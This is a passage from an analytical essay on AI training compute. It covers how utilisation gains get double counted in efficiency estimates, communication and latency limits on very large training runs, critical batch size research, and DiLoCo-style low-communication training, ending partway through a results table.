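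*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with improvements in the models themselves. It compares the same series of ever-larger MoE models with two older designs. Their efficiency grows by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs, the main type of language model before the Transformer, but stays at 2× relative to dense Transformers. Likewise, the software in Byrnes's example contributes 1.5× compared with old software on the new cluster, but nothing compared with the previous year's utilisation.

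*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a forum post from early 2024, shows how to avoid the error in its comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-4. It estimates that GPT-4 used 68 times as many FLOP as GPT-3 but only 40 times as many GPU-hours, adjusted for the speed of the GPUs. The ratio, 1.7, matches the rise in MFU from 19.6% for GPT-3 to a reported 34% for GPT-4.

A forecaster can therefore start from either figure. If they start from growth in GPU-hours, which leaves out utilisation, they should include utilisation among the efficiency gains. If they start from growth in FLOP, which already includes it, they should count only efficiency gains that reduce the FLOP a model needs. Combining the 68× growth in FLOP with an efficiency estimate that includes utilisation would make the result 1.7 times too high. Utilisation rose between these two models by more than a recovery of earlier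 losses, but the rise should still be counted only once.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the formula in which the mistake is most likely to occur:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain here is the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability. Utilisation affects the other factor, training compute, which is the FLOP a run actually performs.

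Multiplying gains can mislead even when none of them involves utilisation, because improvements often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute several changes to small language models saved, individually and together. The individual savings multiply to 21.7×, but the combined saving was 7.9×. Fan and colleagues also found overlap among systems improvements when they removed their scheduling changes one at a time and then all together.

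Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%, a limit that extrapolated gains would soon reach. The post on GPT-3 cites an older Epoch AI model based on the assumption that training would become 1.35 times as hardware-efficient every year, through better parallelisation, smaller number formats and other methods. If utilisation alone had grown that fast from GPT-3's 19.6%, it would have passed 100% in the sixth year.

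### Amodei's compute multipliers

Byrnes suspects that a well-known estimate of AI progress results from double counting. The estimate appears in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei calls an improvement a "compute multiplier" of 2 if it cuts the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million. The improvement may be a change to the model or a more efficient way of running it on the hardware, and Amodei notes that new generations of hardware have the same effect. AI companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10.

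A 2020 paper by Amodei's team estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.68× per year. That figure excluded hardware and how efficiently developers use it, and Amodei thinks progress has sped up since. The essay's guess for the current rate is about 4× per year.

At that rate, seven years of progress would total about 16,000×. Byrnes reads the essay as implying at least 3,000× and cannot find enough improvements to explain it. Anthropic may count the recovery from 40% to 60% as a 1.5× gain, or it may count a new number format as algorithmic progress, although outsiders would credit the new chip that supports the format. Byrnes calls this explanation a guess and is unsure what Amodei meant.

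Amodei's figure is easier to defend as a statement about money. The essay describes the falling cost of a given result, and that cost depends on chip prices and utilisation. In the example of the doubled cluster, a developer with the old software would get only 1.33 times the useful compute for twice the money. The new software would provide 1.5 times as much as the old on that doubled budget. The error arises only if someone assumes that doubling the budget would have doubled useful compute anyway and then counts the 1.5× gain on top.

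Amodei's 4× should therefore be multiplied by growth in spending, not growth in FLOP. Training compute for frontier models has grown by about 5× per year, and Byrnes cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more FLOP each year. If utilisation stayed constant, spending grew by 5 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.8× per year. Multiplying that by 4 gives 15× per year. Using growth in FLOP instead gives 20×, because it counts the cheaper hardware twice. Over five years, that would overstate total growth by a factor of 3.7.

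The 4× rate may also apply only to recent years. Commenters on Byrnes's essay noted that Amodei gives it as the rate "today", and Amodei later applies it to cost decreases in 2023 and 2024. Two years at 4× make 16×, which requires far fewer improvements than 3,000×. Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in earlier years, because more easy improvements were available in 2020. One commenter replied that the field now has many more researchers and perhaps some help from AI.

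Better training data might explain much of the rest. A commenter took it as obvious that compute multipliers include data, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording suggests otherwise. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested how much data matters by combining publicly known model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same period, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better designs and methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments counted compute as 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so changes in utilisation cannot have affected either number.

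Epoch AI considers Amodei's estimate consistent with other evidence. Its best guess for software progress, including better data and training after pretraining, is about 10× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This guess is very uncertain and measures savings in FLOP, not money. But if it is even roughly right, gains unrelated to utilisation could account for the whole 4×.

Byrnes is therefore right about the rule, but his case against Amodei is weaker. Amodei's essay does not multiply its 4× by the growth of compute or break the figure down into utilisation, hardware and other improvements. Readers who treat the whole 4× as algorithmic progress and multiply it by FLOP growth would be making the mistake themselves.

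### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, makes it possible to separate savings in FLOP from other gains in speed. Contestants train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

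Gundlach used AI models to estimate how many FLOP each record-setting run needed. That number fell almost as fast as training time. FLOP savings account for about 28× of the 31× speedup, and all other improvements, including higher utilisation and faster number formats, contributed only about 1.1×. In a version of the contest with a larger model, the other improvements mattered more, but FLOP savings still contributed the most.

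The contest started from software that already had fused kernels and FlashAttention, so many of the easy systems gains had come earlier. To estimate these, Gundlach compared the original training of GPT-2's largest version in 2019 with a 2024 replication:

- The original cost about $50,000 and the replication $672.
- Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per FLOP, and the replication needed about a third of the FLOP.
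- These two factors would have reduced the cost to 50,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 3, or about $1,670.
- The remaining factor is 1,670 ÷ 672, or about 2.5. Gundlach gives 2.25.

The remaining factor depends heavily on the peak throughput assumed for the H100. Gundlach uses 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice the chip's dense 16-bit peak. With the dense 16-bit peak, hardware became only about 5.5 times cheaper per FLOP, which raises the remaining factor to about 4.5. Gundlach warns that the prices and the estimate of GPT-2's training compute could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the true remaining factor could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

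Other estimates differ even more. An analysis by Parker Whitfill, cited by METR, puts the total speedup since 2019 at 707× on fixed hardware, whereas Gundlach's total cost reduction is about 75×. Both put FLOP savings at about 1.6–1.7× per year, so most of the disagreement must concern other gains. Seven years of FLOP savings at that rate come to 27–41×, which would leave a factor of roughly 17 to 26 from other gains in Whitfill's total. This is close to the 20× that Byrnes allows for a fixed setup with a poor first version. Whitfill's figure includes the switch to 16-bit arithmetic, which some of the other estimates may count as a hardware gain.

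The speedrun is a good test of gains on a fixed setup, but it leaves out both pressures in the red-queen argument. The number and type of chips never change, and all eight GPUs fit into one high-bandwidth domain. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients are about 250 MB, and averaging them over the links inside a server takes about 1 millisecond. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the same operation took about 180 milliseconds over the network. The 1.1× figure therefore doesn't measure how much utilisation large clusters would have lost, or how much engineers recovered.

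The 1.1× is also a net figure. Contestants want the shortest time, so they will accept a change that saves many FLOP even if it makes the chips less efficient. Better kernels may then have recovered part of that loss. If so, systems work contributed more than 1.1×, and the contest had a small red-queen effect, caused by changes to the model instead of by more chips.

METR warns that training such a small model probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion parameters, and that the records show only the ideas that worked. Some ideas from the contest carried over to large models. The Muon optimizer first appeared in the third record, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, later adopted it. But Muon also created new work for engineers on large clusters, who had to stop GPUs from repeating one another's calculations.

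## The predicted size at which communication stops efficient scaling

Engineers can keep utilisation high only while they can shorten communication or overlap it with computation. In a large enough training run they would run out of ways to do this, and the result depends on whether the chips lack bandwidth or time.

When bandwidth is too low, more chips still make training faster, but each one contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation then falls roughly with the cube root of the number of chips if engineers split the work in three directions. Eight times as many chips would halve utilisation but still make the cluster four times as fast, so a developer with enough money could keep adding chips.

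If each training step already consists of one minimum delay after another, adding chips cannot shorten it. Doubling the cluster then halves utilisation and leaves the training time unchanged, so no amount of spending can fit a larger run into the same period.

### The model and its results

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published a computer model that estimates where each of these problems begins. For a given amount of training compute, it first sets the size and shape of the neural network:

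- The developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute.
- The batch is about 4 million tokens at GPT-3's training compute and grows with the sixth root of compute.
- The number of layers grows with model size, following the models in the Chinchilla study.

The model searches through combinations of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism for the smallest cluster that can finish training in three months. It calculates the time for each matrix multiplication from the chip's arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and a minimum delay. It assumes servers of eight GPUs joined by a slower network, and it leaves out hardware failures and the attention part of each layer.

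Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that efficient scaling ends when MFU drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The table shows the training compute at which this happens, including for some hypothetical versions of the H100.

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | MoE models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
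| H100, whole cluster joined at the speed of links inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The main prediction is that communication stops dense models from scaling efficiently on H100s at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI, where Erdil worked, estimates that a model trained with this much compute would have around 15 trillion parameters. Training it in three months at 40% utilisation would take about 6.4 million H100s. The cluster would perform 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, about 200 times the rate in Fan and colleagues' test on 12,288 GB300s, so no published measurement comes close to testing the prediction.

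Beyond this threshold, utilisation declines gradually. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the model reaches the latency wall, where no number of chips can finish training in three months unless the developer changes the training method.

### Why the H100's limit is below the A100's

A faster chip can have a lower limit because it needs larger matrix multiplications to stay busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula for the efficiency threshold treats each server as one large chip. In this formula, each matrix multiplication on an A100 server must involve a block of weights of about 16,700 by 16,700 and about 400 tokens to keep the server busy. An H100 server needs a block of 26,400 by 26,400 and about 590 tokens, because arithmetic speed increased more from the A100 to the H100 than network and memory speed did.

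The smallest efficient piece of work is therefore 3.7 times as large for the H100 server as for the A100 server, but the H100 server is only 3.2 times as fast, so it takes 16% longer to finish its piece. For a given model and batch, servers can process only a limited number of these pieces at the same time, so the highest speed at which a cluster can train the model efficiently is about 14% lower with H100s than with A100s.

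The limit on training compute falls by more, about 26%. A model with twice as many parameters can be split into only about twice as many pieces, but it needs four times as much compute because it also trains on twice as many tokens. The formula gives 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the A100 and 1.9 × 10²⁸ for the H100, which round to the values in the table. H100s are still the better choice for any run that is feasible on both chips, since a developer needs far fewer of them.

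### Deriving the latency wall

The latency wall depends on the number of steps in a run and the shortest possible duration of each step. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *B* the batch size in tokens, *L* the number of layers, *t* the training time and *τ* the minimum time for one matrix multiplication and the exchange that follows it.

1. Training on 20*N* tokens in batches of *B* takes 20*N*/*B* steps.
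2. Each step can therefore last at most *tB*/(20*N*).
3. In the simplified model, each layer has two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each must wait for the previous exchange to finish, so a step takes at least 4*Lτ*.
4. The run is possible only if 4*Lτ* is no longer than *tB*/(20*N*).

Rearranging gives the largest model that a developer can train in time *t*:

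*N* ≤ *tB* ÷ (80*Lτ*)

Epoch AI assumes a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a training time of three months, or about 7.9 million seconds. This gives 3.6 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters trained on 20*N* tokens needs 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP at this size.

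At the wall, the run would have about 1.8 billion steps, each consisting of 480 delays of 9 microseconds and lasting 4.3 milliseconds. DeepSeek-V3's steps took about 19 seconds, over 4,000 times as long, so these delays are negligible in training today. They would begin to lower utilisation at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, before the wall, because a pipeline that keeps all its chips busy takes longer per step than the fastest possible pipeline.

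Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication with standard software, and they doubled this to allow for the network, which gives the 9 microseconds. They optimistically assume that the delay does not grow with the number of chips in the exchange. At 6 microseconds per round, an all-reduce that needs only six rounds takes 36 microseconds.

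### How the assumptions change the limits

Small changes in the inputs have a large effect on the limits. If *tB*/(*Lτ*) doubles, a developer can train a model with twice as many parameters on twice as many tokens, which takes four times the compute. The simplified formula for the efficiency threshold depends on training time, batch size and depth in the same way. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

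| Change | Efficiency threshold (FLOP) | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 39 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 1 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10³¹ |
| Nine months instead of three | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| Batch twice as large | 8 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10³¹ |
| Twice as many layers | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delay of 36 microseconds instead of 9 | 2 × 10²⁸ (set by bandwidth) | 1 × 10³⁰ |

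Developers now train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B implies about 39, which would halve both limits. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio the wall would come at about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But developers often train small models for longer than usual because this makes them cheaper to use afterwards, so Beam's ratio is a poor guide to the largest possible run.

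The wall comes from a limit on the number of training steps, and therefore on training tokens. With the original values, a developer can process at most 7.3 quadrillion tokens in three months, whatever the size of the model. A developer could get around the wall by training a larger model on fewer tokens than is optimal, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because the model would learn less from the same compute.

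For a dense run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the model assumes a batch of about 27 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 already used about 60 million in a run with less than 1/6,000 of that compute. That is more than twice what the model's formula gives for a run of its size, even with the formula's allowance for MoE models. The assumed growth in batch size may therefore be too slow. Epoch AI calculates that a faster growth rate from another 2024 study would raise the efficiency threshold to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

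Larger models also tend to be deeper, which lowers the limits. The relation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted to the Chinchilla models gives about 120 layers for a model with 405 billion parameters and about 770 for one with 400 trillion. Growth in batch size roughly cancels this effect, and Epoch AI puts the wall at around 7 × 10³¹ FLOP when it includes the assumed batch growth. The fit only describes the model shapes that DeepMind chose, so both limits would be higher if very large models work equally well with fewer, wider layers.

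Many developers may choose to train for longer than three months. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4× per year since 2020. Training for nine months instead of three would raise both limits ninefold.

The higher threshold for MoE models on H100s depends on the assumption that sparser models can use larger batches. Without it, sparsity would lower the threshold, because each expert would receive fewer tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assume that each token uses only one expert and that the router spreads tokens evenly. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight experts per token, which requires more communication. The MoE figure of 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP is therefore less certain than the figure for dense models.

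### Chips of 2025 and 2026

The published results stop at the H100, but the simplified formula can be applied to a rack of 72 GB300s by treating the rack as one chip. The rack is about 20 times as fast as a server of eight H100s. With 50 GB/s of network bandwidth per GPU, as in Beam's training, the efficiency threshold rises to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With 100 GB/s, as in Fan and colleagues' cluster, bandwidth would suffice until about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, so delays would lower utilisation first.

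The full simulation gives a lower threshold for dense models, 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even with every H100 in the cluster joined at the speed of the links inside a server. A few times 10²⁹ FLOP is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for 72-GPU racks, more than ten times the threshold for standard H100 clusters. Faster links alone can't raise the threshold much further, because latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant aspect of the hardware since 2017, according to Epoch AI.

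Smaller number formats could move the threshold either way. If a developer switches all arithmetic and all data from 16 to 8 bits, each chip computes twice as fast and its links and memory carry twice as many values per second. The formula then gives a threshold four times as high. If only the arithmetic switches to 8 bits, the threshold falls to a sixteenth. Real training runs lie in between, since they usually still send gradients in 16 or 32 bits.

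### The forecast two years later

When Epoch AI presented these results in 2024, it expected training runs to reach the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years. It based this on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest known model and growth of 4–5× per year. At that rate, the implied 400-fold increase would take 3.7 to 4.3 years, until the second half of 2028 or early 2029. The three-year estimate fits Epoch AI's rounder figure of about a 100-fold increase.

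According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is now xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about 1/40 of the efficiency threshold and 1/40,000 of the latency wall. Nearly all the growth since the forecast came in the first few months. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Other developers may have trained larger models without publishing enough information to estimate their compute. A cluster of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of its 8-bit peak would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a seventeenth of the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP threshold. If the largest run at the end of 2026 is that size and growth continues at 5× per year, developers will reach the threshold in the second half of 2028. If the largest run then is only the size of Grok 4's, they will reach it in early 2029.

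The hardware for such a run may exist sooner. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, whose capacity Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100s, could perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% of its peak 16-bit throughput. That is nine times Grok 4's training compute and almost a quarter of the threshold.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs each month by the end of 2027. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, the site could perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over four months. Lee's figure is for many separate runs in parallel, so it excludes the extra communication that a single large run would need.

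By then, the original threshold may no longer apply. It is based on a three-month run on H100 servers with eight GPUs each, and a developer with 72-GPU racks and more time could probably scale efficiently to at least ten times as much compute.

### Power, money and the length of a run

A few months before the Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model appeared, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of several constraints would allow by 2030, assuming runs of two to nine months:

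| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Production of AI chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency wall | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit training runs first, followed by chip production. The range for the latency wall starts higher than all the others, although the range for training data ends higher. The comparison did not include the gradual loss of utilisation, which on H100s begins at a size within the range for power at a single site.

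With H100s, power would still limit training before communication does. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling. The 6.4 million H100s for a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 11 gigawatts, more than twice the power of the largest site in the table. More efficient chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs reduce the power needed for a given amount of compute, but they also change the communication threshold. For 72-GPU racks, that threshold is roughly estimated at a few times 10²⁹ FLOP, which is close to the upper end of the range for one site.

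Spreading a run over several sites would ease the power limit, but the links between sites would be slower. Epoch AI expects bandwidth between data centres to allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP and regards power as the harder problem. Longer distances also increase delays, so the latency wall would limit runs to a smaller size if exchanges within each layer had to travel between sites.

The largest companies can afford a training run at the efficiency threshold. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 per hour that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite, 6.4 million H100s would cost about $49 billion for three months. Performance per dollar has since grown by 49% per year, according to Epoch AI, so two years of progress would reduce the cost to about $22 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion per year.

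A training run at the latency wall, 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, would cost about $22 trillion at the same price per FLOP if its chips ran at 40% utilisation. Their utilisation would be lower, which would raise the cost further. Unless computing became far cheaper, cost would therefore limit training runs long before latency did.

The supply of chips could also slow growth before then. Training compute has grown 5× per year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× per year, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers can outgrow the market only by taking a larger share of it. If the largest runs grew only 2.5× per year from the end of 2026, they would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2029 or in 2030.

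Companies also have other uses for their chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that a larger training run would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them for users and experiments. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, partly because scaling up the work after pretraining would have taken more time and the company was under strong market pressure. Epoch AI expects the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The recent pause in the growth of the largest known runs is therefore weak evidence of any technical limit.

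A longer training run gets more compute from the same cluster, but beyond a certain length a developer does better by starting later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029.

Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, growth must either slow or rely more on additional and faster chips. Relying more on chips would bring developers to the communication threshold sooner, because they would have to perform more FLOP per second.

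## Larger batches and less frequent communication

A developer that can't speed up communication can have the chips communicate less often. One way is to process more tokens per training step, so that a run needs fewer steps. Another is to let groups of chips train separately for many steps before exchanging results. Both change how the model learns, so either can increase the FLOP needed to reach a given loss.

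As the 70-billion-parameter example showed, a larger batch gives the chips more computation to overlap with each gradient exchange. It also reduces pipeline idle time and keeps a run further from the latency wall.

### The critical batch size

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the training data. With a small batch, the estimate is noisy, so adding text makes each step much more useful. Once the batch is very large, the estimate is accurate and doubling the amount of text hardly changes the update.

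McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe this trade-off with a formula. Suppose a model needs *S* steps and *E* training examples to reach a given loss, and *S*min and *E*min are the lowest possible values of each:

(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1

They define the critical batch size, *B*crit, as *E*min/*S*min. For a constant batch size *B*, this gives:

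- steps = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)
- data = *E*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

| Batch size relative to critical | Steps relative to minimum | Data relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 5.5 and requires 1.8 times as much data. Another tenfold increase cuts the steps by a factor of only 1.8 and requires 5.5 times as much data.

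McCandlish and colleagues also found a way to predict the critical batch size without many training runs. They measured how much the gradient varies between examples and compared this with the size of the average gradient. In eight tasks, from image recognition to the game Dota 2, this "gradient noise scale" predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. The scale grows during training because, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain, it takes more samples to distinguish a model from a perfect one when it already predicts well.

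### Growth with the amount of data

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each batch size needed to reach a target loss. They define the critical batch size as the one that needs 20% more data than a small batch to reach that loss. This is stricter than the 2018 definition, which allows twice the data. Under the 2018 formula, a batch that needs 20% more data is only a fifth of *B*crit, so figures based on the two definitions cannot be compared directly.

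The critical size depended mainly on the amount of data. When Zhang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, it hardly changed. When they trained a 302-million-parameter model for longer, it rose. Epoch AI gives their fit in tokens, where *D* is the number of training tokens:

critical batch size = 17.75 × *D*^0.47

The formula gives a critical batch size of 7.7 million tokens for a run on 1 trillion tokens and 27.7 million for 15 trillion, so 15 times the data allows a batch 3.6 times as large. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Llama used batches of about 16 million tokens, which is below the formula's value, and DeepSeek-V3 used about 60 million, which is above it. The batch of 101 million tokens in Fan and colleagues' scaling test would match the critical size only for a run on about 240 trillion tokens.

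These are long extrapolations. The largest model's target loss came from a run on about 25 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 600 times as many.

### Effect on the predicted limits

When Epoch AI assumed the faster batch growth given by Zhang and colleagues' formula, the efficiency threshold rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The shift is so large because, in the simplified formula, the threshold depends on the square of the batch size. A run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would use about 3.2 quadrillion tokens, for which the fit allows a batch of about 340 million, 13 times the 27 million assumed at the original threshold. If the number of layers stayed the same, the threshold would rise about 160-fold, to roughly 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

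But such a run would use about 130,000 times as many tokens as the longest run used to set the target losses, so the higher threshold is possible but untested. DeepSeek researchers found even faster growth, with the cube root of compute, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that many of DeepSeek's models trained on more data than was optimal. Under their most favourable assumptions about batch size and model shape, the threshold could rise by about three orders of magnitude.

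Even with the faster growth, batches would grow more slowly than clusters. If training compute grows 5× per year and developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, the number of training tokens grows 2.2× per year and the critical batch size grows 1.46×. The number of chips has grown by about 1.7× per year, so the number of tokens per chip in each batch would fall by about 14% a year. Developers would still have to rely on some strong scaling, although larger models partly offset this because each copy of the model occupies more chips.

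### Newer measurements

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured the critical batch size at different points in the same training run. They took saved checkpoints of the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued training from each with several batch sizes. After 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch size whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss with smaller ones.

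The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for both models, which supports the finding that model size has little effect on it. The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size, so developers who rely on it may choose batches that are much too small.

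This suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch twice while training the 1-billion-parameter model, from about 4 million to 17 million tokens. The run needed 43% fewer steps than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss. However, if the critical batch size levels off in long runs, the 2024 formula will overestimate it for very large runs. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pattern they observed fits the earlier growth law.

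Several developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi and Qwen, hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it at the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the loss curves for different batch sizes cross during the constant phase, so the 2018 formula does not hold there. A single critical batch size may therefore be a poor guide for such a run.

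A different optimizer could allow larger batches. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that second-order optimizers, which use the curvature of the loss, might greatly increase the critical batch size, but they doubted that such optimizers would be practical for the largest runs. Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes Muon as the simplest second-order optimizer.

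Essential AI compared the Muon optimizer with AdamW, the usual choice, on models of up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens to reach the same loss, and its disadvantage did not shrink as the batch grew. *Muon* (2025), a paper on using the optimizer with MoE models, puts the saving at 10–15% of tokens.

If Muon saves the same percentage of tokens at every batch size, both optimizers lose data efficiency at the same rate as batches grow. Only a growing saving would show that Muon tolerates large batches better. Essential AI found a growing saving mainly at higher target losses, which models reach earlier in training. At lower target losses, the saving was roughly constant. Muon is clearly more efficient per token, but the evidence that it raises the critical batch size is weaker.

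Muon also needs extra arithmetic, which MFU does not count. The amount per step doesn't depend on batch size, so a larger batch spreads it over more tokens. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) reports a typical overhead of 10–20% when each chip has few tokens, which is enough to cancel most or all of the saving.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, keeps ordinary training steps but lets groups of chips drift apart between exchanges:

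1. *M* groups of chips start with the same weights, and each receives different text.
2. Each group trains for *H* steps with its own optimizer. Its chips exchange gradients only with one another.
3. Each group calculates how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point.
4. The groups average these changes.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as a gradient and updates the shared weights. All groups continue from the result.

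Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, and one group lowers it to 0.8 and another to 0.6. The average change is −0.3, so simple averaging would give 0.7. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, so it carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the next one. This produces much better models than simple averaging.

Traffic between groups falls by a factor of *H*. Suppose two sites each train a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, with steps of 1.74 seconds. If they averaged gradients at every step, each site would have to send 140 GB in that time, or 80 GB per second. With an exchange every 30 steps, the average falls to 2.7 GB per second. But a link of that speed would need 52 seconds for each exchange, and in the original version of DiLoCo the chips wait until the exchange finishes.

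Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, removes most of this wait. It divides the weights into fragments, exchanges the fragments at different times and lets training continue during each exchange. The groups must still advance in step, so a failure in one can stop them all.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let each group of Google TPUs run at its own pace. A central program on ordinary processors collects a fragment of the model's weights from the groups that are ready and waits briefly for others. It counts groups that have processed more tokens more heavily, then sends the updated fragment back. In their tests, they split the weights into 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one was due at every step.

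If a group fails, the others keep training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with one failure per chip per year, training in eight groups spent 88% of chip time on useful steps, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can continue on fewer chips after a failure. That failure rate, one per 8,760 chip-hours, is close to the worst among the clusters compared earlier. The experiments on real hardware used only thousands of chips.

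Other methods change how the groups communicate. *NoLoCo* (2025), from the company Gensyn, avoids any operation that involves all the groups and reports up to 4% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) than DiLoCo. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a system for training models with more than 100 billion parameters over slow links.

### What separate training costs

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with data parallelism at the same model size and number of tokens. The DiLoCo groups exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table gives the change in final loss for three of the seven model sizes on which they tuned both methods.

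| Parameters | Loss with data parallelism | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
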